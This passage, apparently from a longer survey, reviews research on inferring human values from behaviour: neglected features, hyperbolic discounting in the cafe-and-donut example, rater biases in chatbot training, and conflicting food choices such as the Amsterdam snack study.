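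Comparing the log odds across pairs of options is a partial check for uneven attention. If attention were even, the log odds of pie over toast would equal those of pie over stew plus those of stew over toast, or 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but they are 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The mismatches made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5 per cent expected from chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes.

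Researchers can estimate attention from behaviour if they already know what the person wants. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated drivers who wanted to reach a goal without hitting parked cars but tended to ignore patches of ice. Because the rewards were known, driving over ice was evidence of inattention. The method estimated drivers' tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than their tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for a crash was so large that nearly all the drivers took parked cars into account anyway. A robot learning values has a harder problem because it has to infer both the rewards and what people notice.

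### Finding the neglected feature and asking about it

Merker and colleagues look for neglect in how much a feature varies between demonstrations. If someone is taking care to keep a cup upright, its tilt will be much the same each time. If they aren't thinking about the laptop, the cup may pass 10 centimetres from it once and 50 the next time. The method works as follows:

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations.
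2. It compares that figure with simulated demonstrations, some by people who attend to the feature and some by people who ignore it. This is necessary because a large spread in distance and a large spread in tilt are not the same thing.
3. For every possible combination of neglected features, it calculates how well that combination explains the variation, and picks the most probable one. A language model's judgement of which features matter for the task serves as the starting assumption.
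4. The robot names the neglected features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β. For the laptop, β is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones. For the other features, it is the other way round.

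The first three steps can't distinguish inattention from indifference, because someone who doesn't care about the laptop will also pass it at widely varying distances. The robot can only tell the two apart by asking. Variation also doesn't reliably show when options are missing. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, the distance may hardly vary, and the robot could mistake the effect of the room's layout for care.

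Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. Four features mattered: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these, then up to five more on whatever the robot asked about. Whichever single feature was neglected, the method learned better rewards than asking about features at random did. With two neglected, the advantage remained, but its size depended on the pair. However, the simulated teachers matched the model's assumptions exactly, because they either ignored a feature completely or attended to it reliably.

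Twelve people then taught a real Franka robot arm by moving it with their hands. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed what it had learned, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues scored the learned rewards on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test movements. The score improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

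The improvement is small, and most of it seems to have come from fitting a separate β for each feature. When the researchers gave every feature the same β, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the robot can justifiably assume that someone was thinking about the laptop only if it has asked them to, so asking still matters even if it barely improves the demonstrations.

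The wording also caused trouble, because some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others kept as far away as they could.

The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in a home. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers told participants at the start that all four goals mattered. Because nobody was indifferent to the laptop, the study tested whether asking people about a feature corrects their neglect of it, but not whether asking distinguishes neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask people whether the feature matters to them.

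As with Abbeel and Ng's method, someone also has to supply the candidate features. The language model can only remove items from that list. It is told to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it, and to leave it out when in doubt. That works for forks and apples on a table when the task is to carry coffee, but it would work badly for the father's cup, which a typical person would see as old crockery. Attachments are often peculiar to one household, so this filter could easily remove the feature the robot needs to ask about.

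A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Before asking for them, the robot discards what it thinks it has learned about the neglected feature. In a kitchen test, a robot arm carried a knife past a box standing in for a cat. When the demonstrator had originally neglected the distance to the cat, a robot using a standard method still carried the knife much closer to it after 10 comparisons than one using the new method, because the standard method had started from a misleading estimate and hadn't corrected it.

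The follow-up also found that, in simulation, telling people to focus on the neglected feature helped at first, but the learned rewards later got worse if only one feature had been neglected. Answers about the cat alone contain no information about how to balance the cat against the stove. Asking people to think only about attachment would have the same flaw for a robot that needs to weigh attachment against nutrition. In food-choice experiments, a cue to think about health can likewise change the balance it is meant to reveal.

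### Why people say they preferred a reply

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between replies, but those choices may not reflect people's values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons people gave for their choices. They selected 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, by 200 people, from PRISM, an existing collection of chats with language models. A language model then sorted the reasons in people's written feedback, which could contain more than one reason.

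Only 11.4 per cent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 per cent, factual accuracy in 29.5 per cent and fluency in 17.4 per cent. If a learner's only features are values, it has to attribute all these choices to values. Someone who prefers a clear, useful answer about immigration to a rambling one may then appear to endorse the clear answer's politics.

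The low figure has the same three possible explanations as the father's choice of cup. People may not have cared about the values in the replies, they may not have noticed them, or the two replies may have expressed values too similar to choose between. Yao and colleagues also measured how far apart the values in each pair of replies were, which provides some evidence on the third explanation. In the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, 5.7 per cent of the feedback mentioned values. The figure rose to 15.5 per cent in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9 and then 10.4 per cent where the values differed most. A lack of contrast may explain the very low figure in the first quarter, but it can't explain why so few people mentioned values when the replies differed sharply.

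People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and someone who calls a reply helpful may partly mean that they agree with it. The 11.4 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much values influenced the choices. The figure does mean that a learner should include helpfulness, accuracy and fluency among its features before it attributes what remains to values. Yao and colleagues ask people directly to rank the values behind their answers, which avoids guessing those values from choices that people may have made for other reasons.

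## Modelling systematic mistakes: the donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

People also choose badly when they have noticed everything and every option is open to them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that relies on the softmax rule can explain bad choices only as noise, and noise can't explain smoking every day. Under this rule, people take the better of two options at least half the time, whatever the value of β. Someone who preferred not to smoke would therefore have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of smoking 30 days in a row. The learner infers that this person values smoking, and another month of data makes it more certain. It also correctly predicts that the person will smoke tomorrow, so checking its predictions won't expose the error.

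A model that treats mistakes as random noise also misses errors that consistently go in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student may have underestimated the work, or may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A noise model can't distinguish between these explanations, but a learner can correct for the mistake if it takes into account that people usually underestimate how long tasks take. This requires a better *planner*, the part of a model of human choice that turns a reward function into actions, including the person's mistakes.

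### How a short delay reverses a preference

Evans and colleagues built a planner with two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward that is $d$ steps away at

$$\frac{\text{value}}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts delay. The value falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

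Real people seem to be biased towards the present, although several studies have failed to find the bias for money. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students that found a strong bias for both money and food. The students' present-bias scores also predicted their drinking and their marks at school.

In an invented example, Alice is walking to a vegetarian cafe that is worth 10 to her. On the way she passes a donut shop, and a donut is worth 6. With $k = 1$, the two values change as she walks:

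| Steps to donut | Steps to cafe | Discounted value of donut | Discounted value of cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3.33 |

She sets out for the cafe because she values it at 1.67 and the donut shop at 1.5. When she reaches the donut shop, she values it at 6 and the cafe at 3.33, so she goes in. She has learned nothing on the way, and her tastes have not changed.

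Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a *naive* agent, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, a *sophisticated* agent with similar tastes, does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If the detour adds one step and the cafe is worth 12, Beth values the cafe at 12/7, or 1.71, by that route, which still beats the donut at 1.5. If the cafe is worth only 10, its value by the detour falls to 1.43, and Beth heads straight for the donut, even though she values the cafe itself more and foresees that she would change her mind.

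The two agents differ in one detail of the calculation. The expected value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps from now, is

$$EU_{s,d}(a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{s',\,d+1}(a')\right]$$

Here $U$ is the undiscounted value of the action, $s'$ is the situation it leads to, and $a'$ is what the agent expects to do there. Alice predicts $a'$ as if she will still be discounting from today, with a delay of $d + 1$. Beth predicts it with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will actually evaluate her options when she gets there. Both then choose using the softmax rule.

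The same bias could mislead a robot about attachment. A family that kills a pet hen gets the dinner at once but may feel the loss mostly later. If they feel it four days later and $k$ is 1 per day, the loss counts for only a fifth of its value when they decide. A learner that ignores discounting would infer a weight of −0.4 on attachment when the real weight is −2. At −0.4, the robot is indifferent between serving toast and cooking the cat.

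### Working back from the route to the values

If the only donut shop were on the road to the cafe, an observer couldn't tell Alice from someone who had wanted a donut all along. Evans and colleagues therefore put a second branch of the donut chain slightly closer to her starting point. Someone who wanted a donut from the beginning would have gone there. Alice walks towards the cafe, then turns into the farther branch, which is a poor way to get either meal.

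An observer can learn a good deal about her values from her inconsistency. In the invented example, suppose she texts a friend that she is off to the cafe, and the robot sees the text. At that point the cafe must be worth more than 9 to her, or she would have planned to get the donut. It must also be worth less than 18, or she would have walked past the donut shop. Evans and colleagues' model showed the same pattern on their map. If Alice is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, but not so much more that she could resist the donut.

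The robot can also compare this explanation with noise. Suppose β is 1. If Alice didn't discount delay, she would compare the same two values at the start and at the door. If her chance of picking the cafe is $p$ each time, the chance that she picks it first and the donut second is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25 per cent. With hyperbolic discounting and the values in the table, it is 54 per cent times 94 per cent, or about 51 per cent. One such walk is therefore at least twice as likely with discounting as without it, and five are at least 34 times as likely.

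False beliefs make it harder to infer what someone values. Beth's detour takes her past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. To allow for this, the model gives each agent a probability for every fact she is unsure of, and she picks the action with the highest expected value. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, the value she places on noodles doesn't affect the calculation, so any figure fits equally well, as happened with the weight on attachment in the record of stew and toast.

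Evans and colleagues estimate everything together. They describe an agent by five things: her beliefs, her values, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), her $k$ and her level of noise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination $\theta$ after the observed actions:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

They started with every value in a fixed range equally likely, divided each range into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination. The result is a set of possible explanations in which the values are linked. For Beth, a higher value for the cafe has to go with a higher $k$, since someone who valued the cafe highly and discounted little could have walked straight past the donuts.

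Evans and colleagues apply their model to three walks by one agent, who ends up at the donut chain twice and reaches the cafe once, by Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05 either way, that the agent prefers the cafe, whereas a learner that counted choices would infer a preference for donuts. The detour is the main evidence for the cafe, because an agent who simply liked donuts would have had no reason to take it. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

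A probability of 0.59 only slightly favours the cafe, and it depends on the starting assumptions. It rises if the researchers assume that very noisy agents are less likely.

Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences are sensible by asking people to make them too. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations of the route from 1 to 3. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. The earlier walks and the ready-made list of explanations both made these answers easier to reach.

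In the second experiment, participants (31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's) wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the cafe. The reported interval, 47 to 61 per cent, includes an even split, so this result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they agree with the model.

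### What the small grids leave open

No real person walked these routes, so nobody knows whether the model recovers anyone's values. The experiments compare its guesses with people's guesses, and both could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues say their priorities for further work are more realistic settings and a better standard of comparison. They also specified in advance which mistakes the model could infer, and discovering them without such help is a harder problem. The model counts Alice's undiscounted values as her real preferences, which is a judgement that what she wanted when she set out matters more than what she wanted at the door.

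Longer observation doesn't remove all the doubt either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what a learner could infer from unlimited data if it already knew how the person discounts. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and buys the membership. One step later, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so a naive member goes home without exercising.

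A person with different values would do the same. Suppose buying a membership is a small pleasure worth 1, exercising is worth −1, and the benefits are worth nothing. The first person assigns the same values to buying and exercising when deciding, so even the softmax odds are identical. But to help, a robot must distinguish between the two. Without discounting, the full plan is worth 13 to the first person, who would gain from encouragement to exercise, while the second is better off at home.

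Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in almost any environment where every course of action eventually ends. For any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but a different best plan under exponential discounting, which reduces a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. This holds unless the exponential discount rate matches the person's own over the first step. So even a perfect model of the bias may not be enough to infer what the person would want without it.

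It may not know the strength of the bias either. Economists often use a simpler formula that multiplies the value of every future reward by a present-bias factor $b$, and by a further factor $\delta$ for each period of delay. A reward one period away counts for $b\delta$ of its value, and a reward two periods away for $b\delta^2$. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the usual kind of choice data is normally enough to determine both factors in principle. In practice, they could estimate the product $b\delta$ precisely but neither factor well.

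The difference matters because the same product of $b$ and δ, 0.6, can describe two sorts of people. Someone with $b = 0.6$ and δ = 1 makes patient plans and breaks them, while someone with $b = 1$ and δ = 0.6 is consistently impatient and has no better intentions that a helper could support. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for broken plans, or for people who give something up to restrict their own future choices, such as savers who lock money away. Beth's detour is evidence of this kind, since she walks an extra step to keep herself away from the donuts.

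### When mistakes make values easier to infer

Biased people can reveal more about their values than rational ones, as the walk to the cafe shows. Someone who doesn't discount goes to the cafe whenever it is worth more than 6, so reaching it reveals only that its value is above 6. Alice heads for the donut from the start if the cafe is worth less than 9, changes her mind on the way if it is worth between 9 and 18, and reaches the cafe if it is worth more than 18. Her behaviour therefore divides the possible values into three ranges instead of two.

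Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how general this is. They started from the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a situation is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They altered one part of the equation at a time to get eight biases. For example, changing the probabilities produces a person who is too optimistic or overestimates their control over chance, and changing the discount on future rewards produces a short-sighted one.

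The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the bias and its strength and had to identify the reward function. For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

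In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, drivers had one of four reward functions and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The learner was scored by log loss, which is low when the learner gives a high probability to the true reward. Guessing among four options scores ln 4, or 1.386. With drivers who planned 7 steps ahead, the learner scored 1.383. It had learned almost nothing, because these drivers all merged between two other cars whatever they valued. With drivers who planned 3 steps ahead, it scored 0.690, about as good as narrowing four options to two. What these drivers did depended more on their reward, since those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

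Learners can use this information only if they have a roughly accurate model of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias was often good enough even when the assumed strength was wrong, while treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing. They tested this only on simulated people, each with a single bias of fixed strength.

### Biases that change from one choice to the next

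People change while a machine is observing them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries films of every genre before discovering that they like thrillers most. Their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, and the recommendation system isn't told when they stopped exploring.

What the system can learn depends on how the person learns. If we assume only that the person's choices become, on average, as good as always making the best one, the system can find their favourite by copying their latest choice, but it can't work out their values. A viewer who always picks thrillers may think every other genre is worthless, or just as good as thrillers. If the viewer follows the softmax rule, with estimates that approach their true tastes, their less frequent choices show how much less they like the other genres.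 Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system's average error then shrinks as it watches. Their bound gets weaker the more rarely the person picks the least popular option, so it guarantees little about things people almost never do, such as eating a pet.

That guarantee also assumes that people eventually learn what they like. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that confirmation bias can prevent this. The surer their simulated users are of a choice, the more they tend to register its bad results as good ones. Some settle permanently on a poor option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

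An observer may have no way of noticing that someone is making a systematic mistake. This can happen even with a simpler bias that doesn't depend on what the person already believes. Suppose half of a takeaway's meals are good, and a customer mistakes half the bad ones for good. This customer orders exactly as a customer who judged every meal correctly would if three quarters of the meals were good. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish the two customers by their choices alone, and the programs they trained to try scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. An observer who also knew which meals were actually good could tell the customers apart.

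In a proposed test for confirmation bias, the observer makes an option fail repeatedly to see whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or carries on. In simulation, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate biased from unbiased users well. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A household robot could more reasonably show the user a record of past meals.

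How far ahead people plan also varies, and here the evidence comes from real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns a single reward function along with several planners that look different distances ahead, between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds on the highway. Another part of the model sets how much to rely on each planner in each situation.

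| Method | Actions predicted correctly, pedestrian | Actions predicted correctly, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planners, fixed mix within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, mix varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Holding foresight constant over time still gave more than half the improvement over the standard method. The best predictions came from copying people without inferring any values. The rewards inferred by the new method were also similar to the standard method's. Averaged across participants, the correlation between them was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not much lower than the correlation between two runs of the new method. Modelling people's planning better therefore changed the predictions more than it changed the inferred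 values, and the study had no independent measure of those values to show whether they had become more accurate.

Kim and colleagues checked their foresight estimates against questionnaires. Pedestrians whose estimated foresight varied less reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task scores. Impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when there was a car ahead. That link remained significant after the same adjustment, but the foresight measure it relied on varied a good deal between training runs.

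The people who rate chatbot answers can be biased on one question and careful on the next. A well-known example is the Linda problem. People read about a politically active philosophy graduate and say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* has a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a rater's chosen answer reflects such a bias, and sets β for that one judgement:

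$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is a threshold and $m$ controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and $m = 10$, a judgement with $D = 0.1$ has a β of 0.98, and one with $D = 0.9$ has a β of 0.02. Because $D$ depends on the answer the rater chose, someone who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps nearly full influence.

Evans and colleagues' model uses Alice's mistake to learn about her values. In this approach, a low β only makes the learner give a judgement less weight, but that can be enough to reverse the result. If three raters fall for a bias and one doesn't, the right answer wins as long as each biased judgement has less than a third of the weight of the good one.

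The researchers tested this with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, the language model trained with varying β gave the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time. It was right about 1.8 per cent of the time when trained with a fixed β, and 42.4 per cent of the time without this training. A second test had only 21 questions, too few to establish an improvement over the model without this training.

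The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For biases it recognised correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently had the answer backwards.

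The researchers could score the results because these questions have right answers, but questions about how much to care for something usually don't. One of the biases in the smaller test is the sunk cost fallacy, which means sticking with something because of what one has already put into it. A judge looking for this fallacy might see it in the father who drinks from his late mother's cup, and then discount the choices that show his attachment. The researchers acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that their method corrects only biases that psychologists have long studied. That defence is reasonable for the Linda problem but much weaker for the father's cup.

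## Deciding which choices count when they conflict: evidence from food and feeds

When Alice set out for the cafe and ended up with a donut, Evans and colleagues' model treated the cafe as what she really wanted. Someone had to judge which choice counted, and a kitchen robot would need a similar judgement, because people's choices about food often conflict. If someone plans to eat an apple and then eats a chocolate bar, the robot would infer one weight on nutrition from the plan and a different one from the snack.

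### How far the weight moves

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. People could choose fruit (apples or bananas) or junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). Each person picked a snack to receive in a week, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. A week later the researchers came back at the promised time, said nothing about the earlier choice, and let everyone take whatever they liked.

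| Time of the advance choice | Time of eating | Chose junk food a week ahead | Chose junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 78% | 92% |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | about 55% | 88% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 44% | 82% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 26% | 70% |

Overall, about 51 per cent chose junk food in advance and 83 per cent on the day. Nearly everyone who changed their mind switched from fruit to junk food. About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit switched, compared with about 5 of the 101 who had planned to eat junk food.

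To see what this does to a weight, suppose that the junk food is 2 units tastier, the fruit is 2 units healthier, and the weight on taste is 1. (For people with enough to eat, healthiness is most of what "nutrition" means.) With β set to 1 and $w_h$ as the weight on health:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{junk food})}{P(\text{fruit})} = 2 - 2w_h$$

The advance choices give a $w_h$ of about 1, and the choices on the day give about 0.2. The range is wider when the groups are taken separately, from 1.5 for people choosing after lunch what to eat after lunch a week later, to −0.2 for the group in the top row when choosing on the day, as if they disliked healthy food. The data would fit equally well if the weight on health stayed at 1 and the weight on taste rose from 1 to 1.8, because a choice between two kinds of snack gives only one number.

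The researchers used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, which they didn't measure directly. Many participants also felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, which probably made the difference between the two choices smaller.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) found the same kind of reversal with groceries. In field experiments with two home delivery programmes, customers' advance orders differed substantially from their choices just before delivery.

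The weight can also change within a few minutes, with no change in hunger or delay. Hare, Malmaud and Rangel (2011), in *Focusing Attention on the Health Aspects of Foods Changes Value Signals*, showed pictures of 180 foods to 33 people in a brain scanner. The participants, who weren't dieting and hadn't eaten for three hours, said whether they wanted to eat each food at the end of the experiment. The researchers then enforced one answer at random, so a false "yes" could mean having to eat a food they didn't want.

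Before each block of ten foods, participants saw an instruction to consider the foods' healthiness, their taste, or whatever came naturally to mind. The instructions stressed that they should always choose what they preferred. They accepted 50 per cent of foods when considering whatever came naturally to mind and 34 per cent when told to consider health. The health ratings they later gave the foods predicted their choices more strongly after the health cue, and their taste ratings predicted them less strongly. The taste cue made no significant difference to which foods they accepted. Hare and colleagues think this is because participants were already giving taste a lot of weight.

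That explanation suggests that people neglect health without a cue, much as the teacher with the coffee cup neglected the laptop. But the weight they give health after the cue isn't necessarily right, since the cue may lead them to overrate it.

Later food studies broadly show that the setting matters, but their findings differ on how. In *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices*, people chose more healthily when researchers directed their attention to healthy food, with no significant difference between thinking about its healthiness and thinking about its taste. *From attributes to value* tested colour-coded food labels and found the expected changes in brain activity for some colours but not others.

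Laboratory estimates of how much people value health may also fail to predict what they eat. *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment* estimated how much health mattered to people from their brain responses to food, then measured what they ate from a buffet. The estimates were about the same for lean and overweight participants, and in both groups people with higher estimates ate a larger share of healthy food. Yet overweight participants ate a larger share of unhealthy food than lean participants with the same estimate. A robot relying on these estimates would be roughly right about who in each group ate most healthily, but wrong about how much unhealthy food people would eat.

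### How much soda do people drink by mistake?

Economists have tried to estimate the difference between what people buy and what they would buy without certain mistakes. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, combined the shopping records of thousands of American households with survey data on people's knowledge of nutrition and whether they thought they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

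They then estimated that the average household would buy 31 to 37 per cent less soda if it knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and nutritionists do and had no self-control problem.

The method compares different households, so it works only if well-informed people who report good self-control don't also like soda less. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for income, other demographics and what people said about their tastes, but they can't entirely rule out such a difference. Someone who thinks a drink contains much less sugar than it does is wrong about a fact and would probably want a robot to allow for it. The evidence for poor self-control is less clear, because it rests on people saying that they drink more than they *should*. They might say so because they want to drink less or because they know that doctors disapprove.

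### Averaging, or letting the weights vary

A learner faced with conflicting choices can average them, let the weights depend on the setting, or decide that some choices count for more.

Averaging is the easiest option, and a standard softmax fit does it by default if the model doesn't include the setting. But the result depends on the mix of settings the robot saw. If it pooled both choices by all 200 people in Amsterdam, it would get a $w_h$ of about 0.65. If nine in ten of the choices it saw were made on the spot, it would get about 0.3. A household robot will probably see far more snacking than meal planning, so its average will mostly reflect the snacking.

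Letting the weights vary between settings predicts behaviour better. The robot could fit one weight for hungry afternoons and another for orders placed after lunch, and predict both correctly. But it still couldn't determine which weight to use when packing a snack on Monday for Friday afternoon, because that decision belongs to both settings.

The robot can also change the setting. If it scores each snack by the weights people have when they eat, it may do better by serving lunch late, since hungry people are delighted by a chocolate bar. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this problem is general because systems that people use every day help form their preferences, so matching those preferences at each moment isn't enough. They propose treating preferences as changing under the system's influence, and limiting that influence.

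But people sometimes have good reason to choose differently in different settings. A hungry person gets more out of a chocolate bar than someone who has just had lunch, so a robot shouldn't serve both the same snack just to be consistent.

The economist Amartya Sen made a more general version of this point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Suppose a guest is offered a fruit basket with a single apple and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Under the softmax rule, adding a second apple can't change the odds between the first apple and nothing, so the guest looks irrational. But the guest has a consistent aim, to have an apple without depriving anyone else of the last one. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine,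 because they would learn something about the acquaintance from the offer.

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether two choices are inconsistent without knowing what the person was trying to do.

A robot can explain the guest's choices by adding a feature for taking the last one. It would need a similar feature for a family that will roast one of its six hens but never its only hen. With enough of these features, however, the robot could explain any behaviour as consistent, including smoking every day while wishing to quit. Somebody has to decide which differences between settings are good reasons for choosing differently, and the robot can't learn that from choices alone.

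### Rules for privileging some choices

The most cautious rule comes from Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe each decision by the options and by everything else about the setting that might affect the choice without being a reason for it, such as the order of the items on a menu. One option then counts as better than another only if the choices never conflict:

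$$x \; P^* \; y \quad \text{if the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

The condition has to hold for every menu and every setting. Where choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking.

Applied to the two choices each person made in Amsterdam, this rule ranks junk food above fruit for about 96 of the 200 people, and fruit above junk food for about 29. It ranks neither food higher for the remaining 75 or so, who changed their minds. More observations could only increase that number, since another setting may reveal a conflict but can't remove one. And if people make random slips, as the softmax rule assumes, everyone will eventually choose every option, and no option will rank above another. In practice the learner has to ignore rare exceptions, so someone must decide how rare they have to be.

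Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to shrink the gaps by discarding choices made by people who misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. The evidence for discarding a choice has to come from outside the choice, for instance from what the person had looked at or knew. This works well for the pedestrian and for the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts, but it helps much less with the chocolate bar, since everyone in Amsterdam could see what they were taking.

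Even the cautious rule may be enough to keep the robot from cooking the cat. If the family refuses to eat the cat whether they are hungry or full, planning ahead or standing in front of the fridge, their choices don't conflict. From the rule, the robot learns only that the family ranks toast above cat, not how strongly they prefer it, but the ranking is enough for it to choose correctly between the two.

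When choices conflict, those made in advance and with good information are usually given more weight. Under this rule the weight on health in Amsterdam is about 1, and the afternoon chocolate bars are lapses. But the advance choices weren't made in a neutral state either. Among people choosing a snack to eat after lunch, 26 per cent picked junk food if they had just eaten and 44 per cent if they were hungry when they chose. Read and van Leeuwen think a choice with delayed consequences should follow the preferences the person will have when the consequences arrive. If so, a well-fed person choosing a snack for an afternoon when they will be hungry should pick what they will want then.

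Hunger doesn't explain everything. People who chose in the late afternoon for the late afternoon were presumably about as hungry both times, but they still took more junk food on the day than they had chosen in advance. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, since both expect their future selves to show restraint that they aren't willing to show now. The advance choice may reflect better judgement, or it may just be easier to make because the person doesn't have to go without the chocolate yet.

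It would help to know whether people want to be held to their advance choices. When Sadoff and colleagues offered grocery customers the chance to commit to their advance orders, about half took it, but those who changed their minds most were less likely to commit. The researchers suggest that these customers don't realise how inconsistent they are. If so, the people who would benefit most from a robot that held them to their plans would be the least likely to ask for one. But some of them may just want to be able to change their minds, and then the robot would be imposing a preference they don't have.

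Under **reflective endorsement**, the robot would show the person both choices and ask which one they stand by after thinking it over, rather than deciding in advance which one counts. They might say that the chocolate was a mistake, or that they'd had a long day and enjoyed it. Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among their conditions for acceptable influence on people's preferences.

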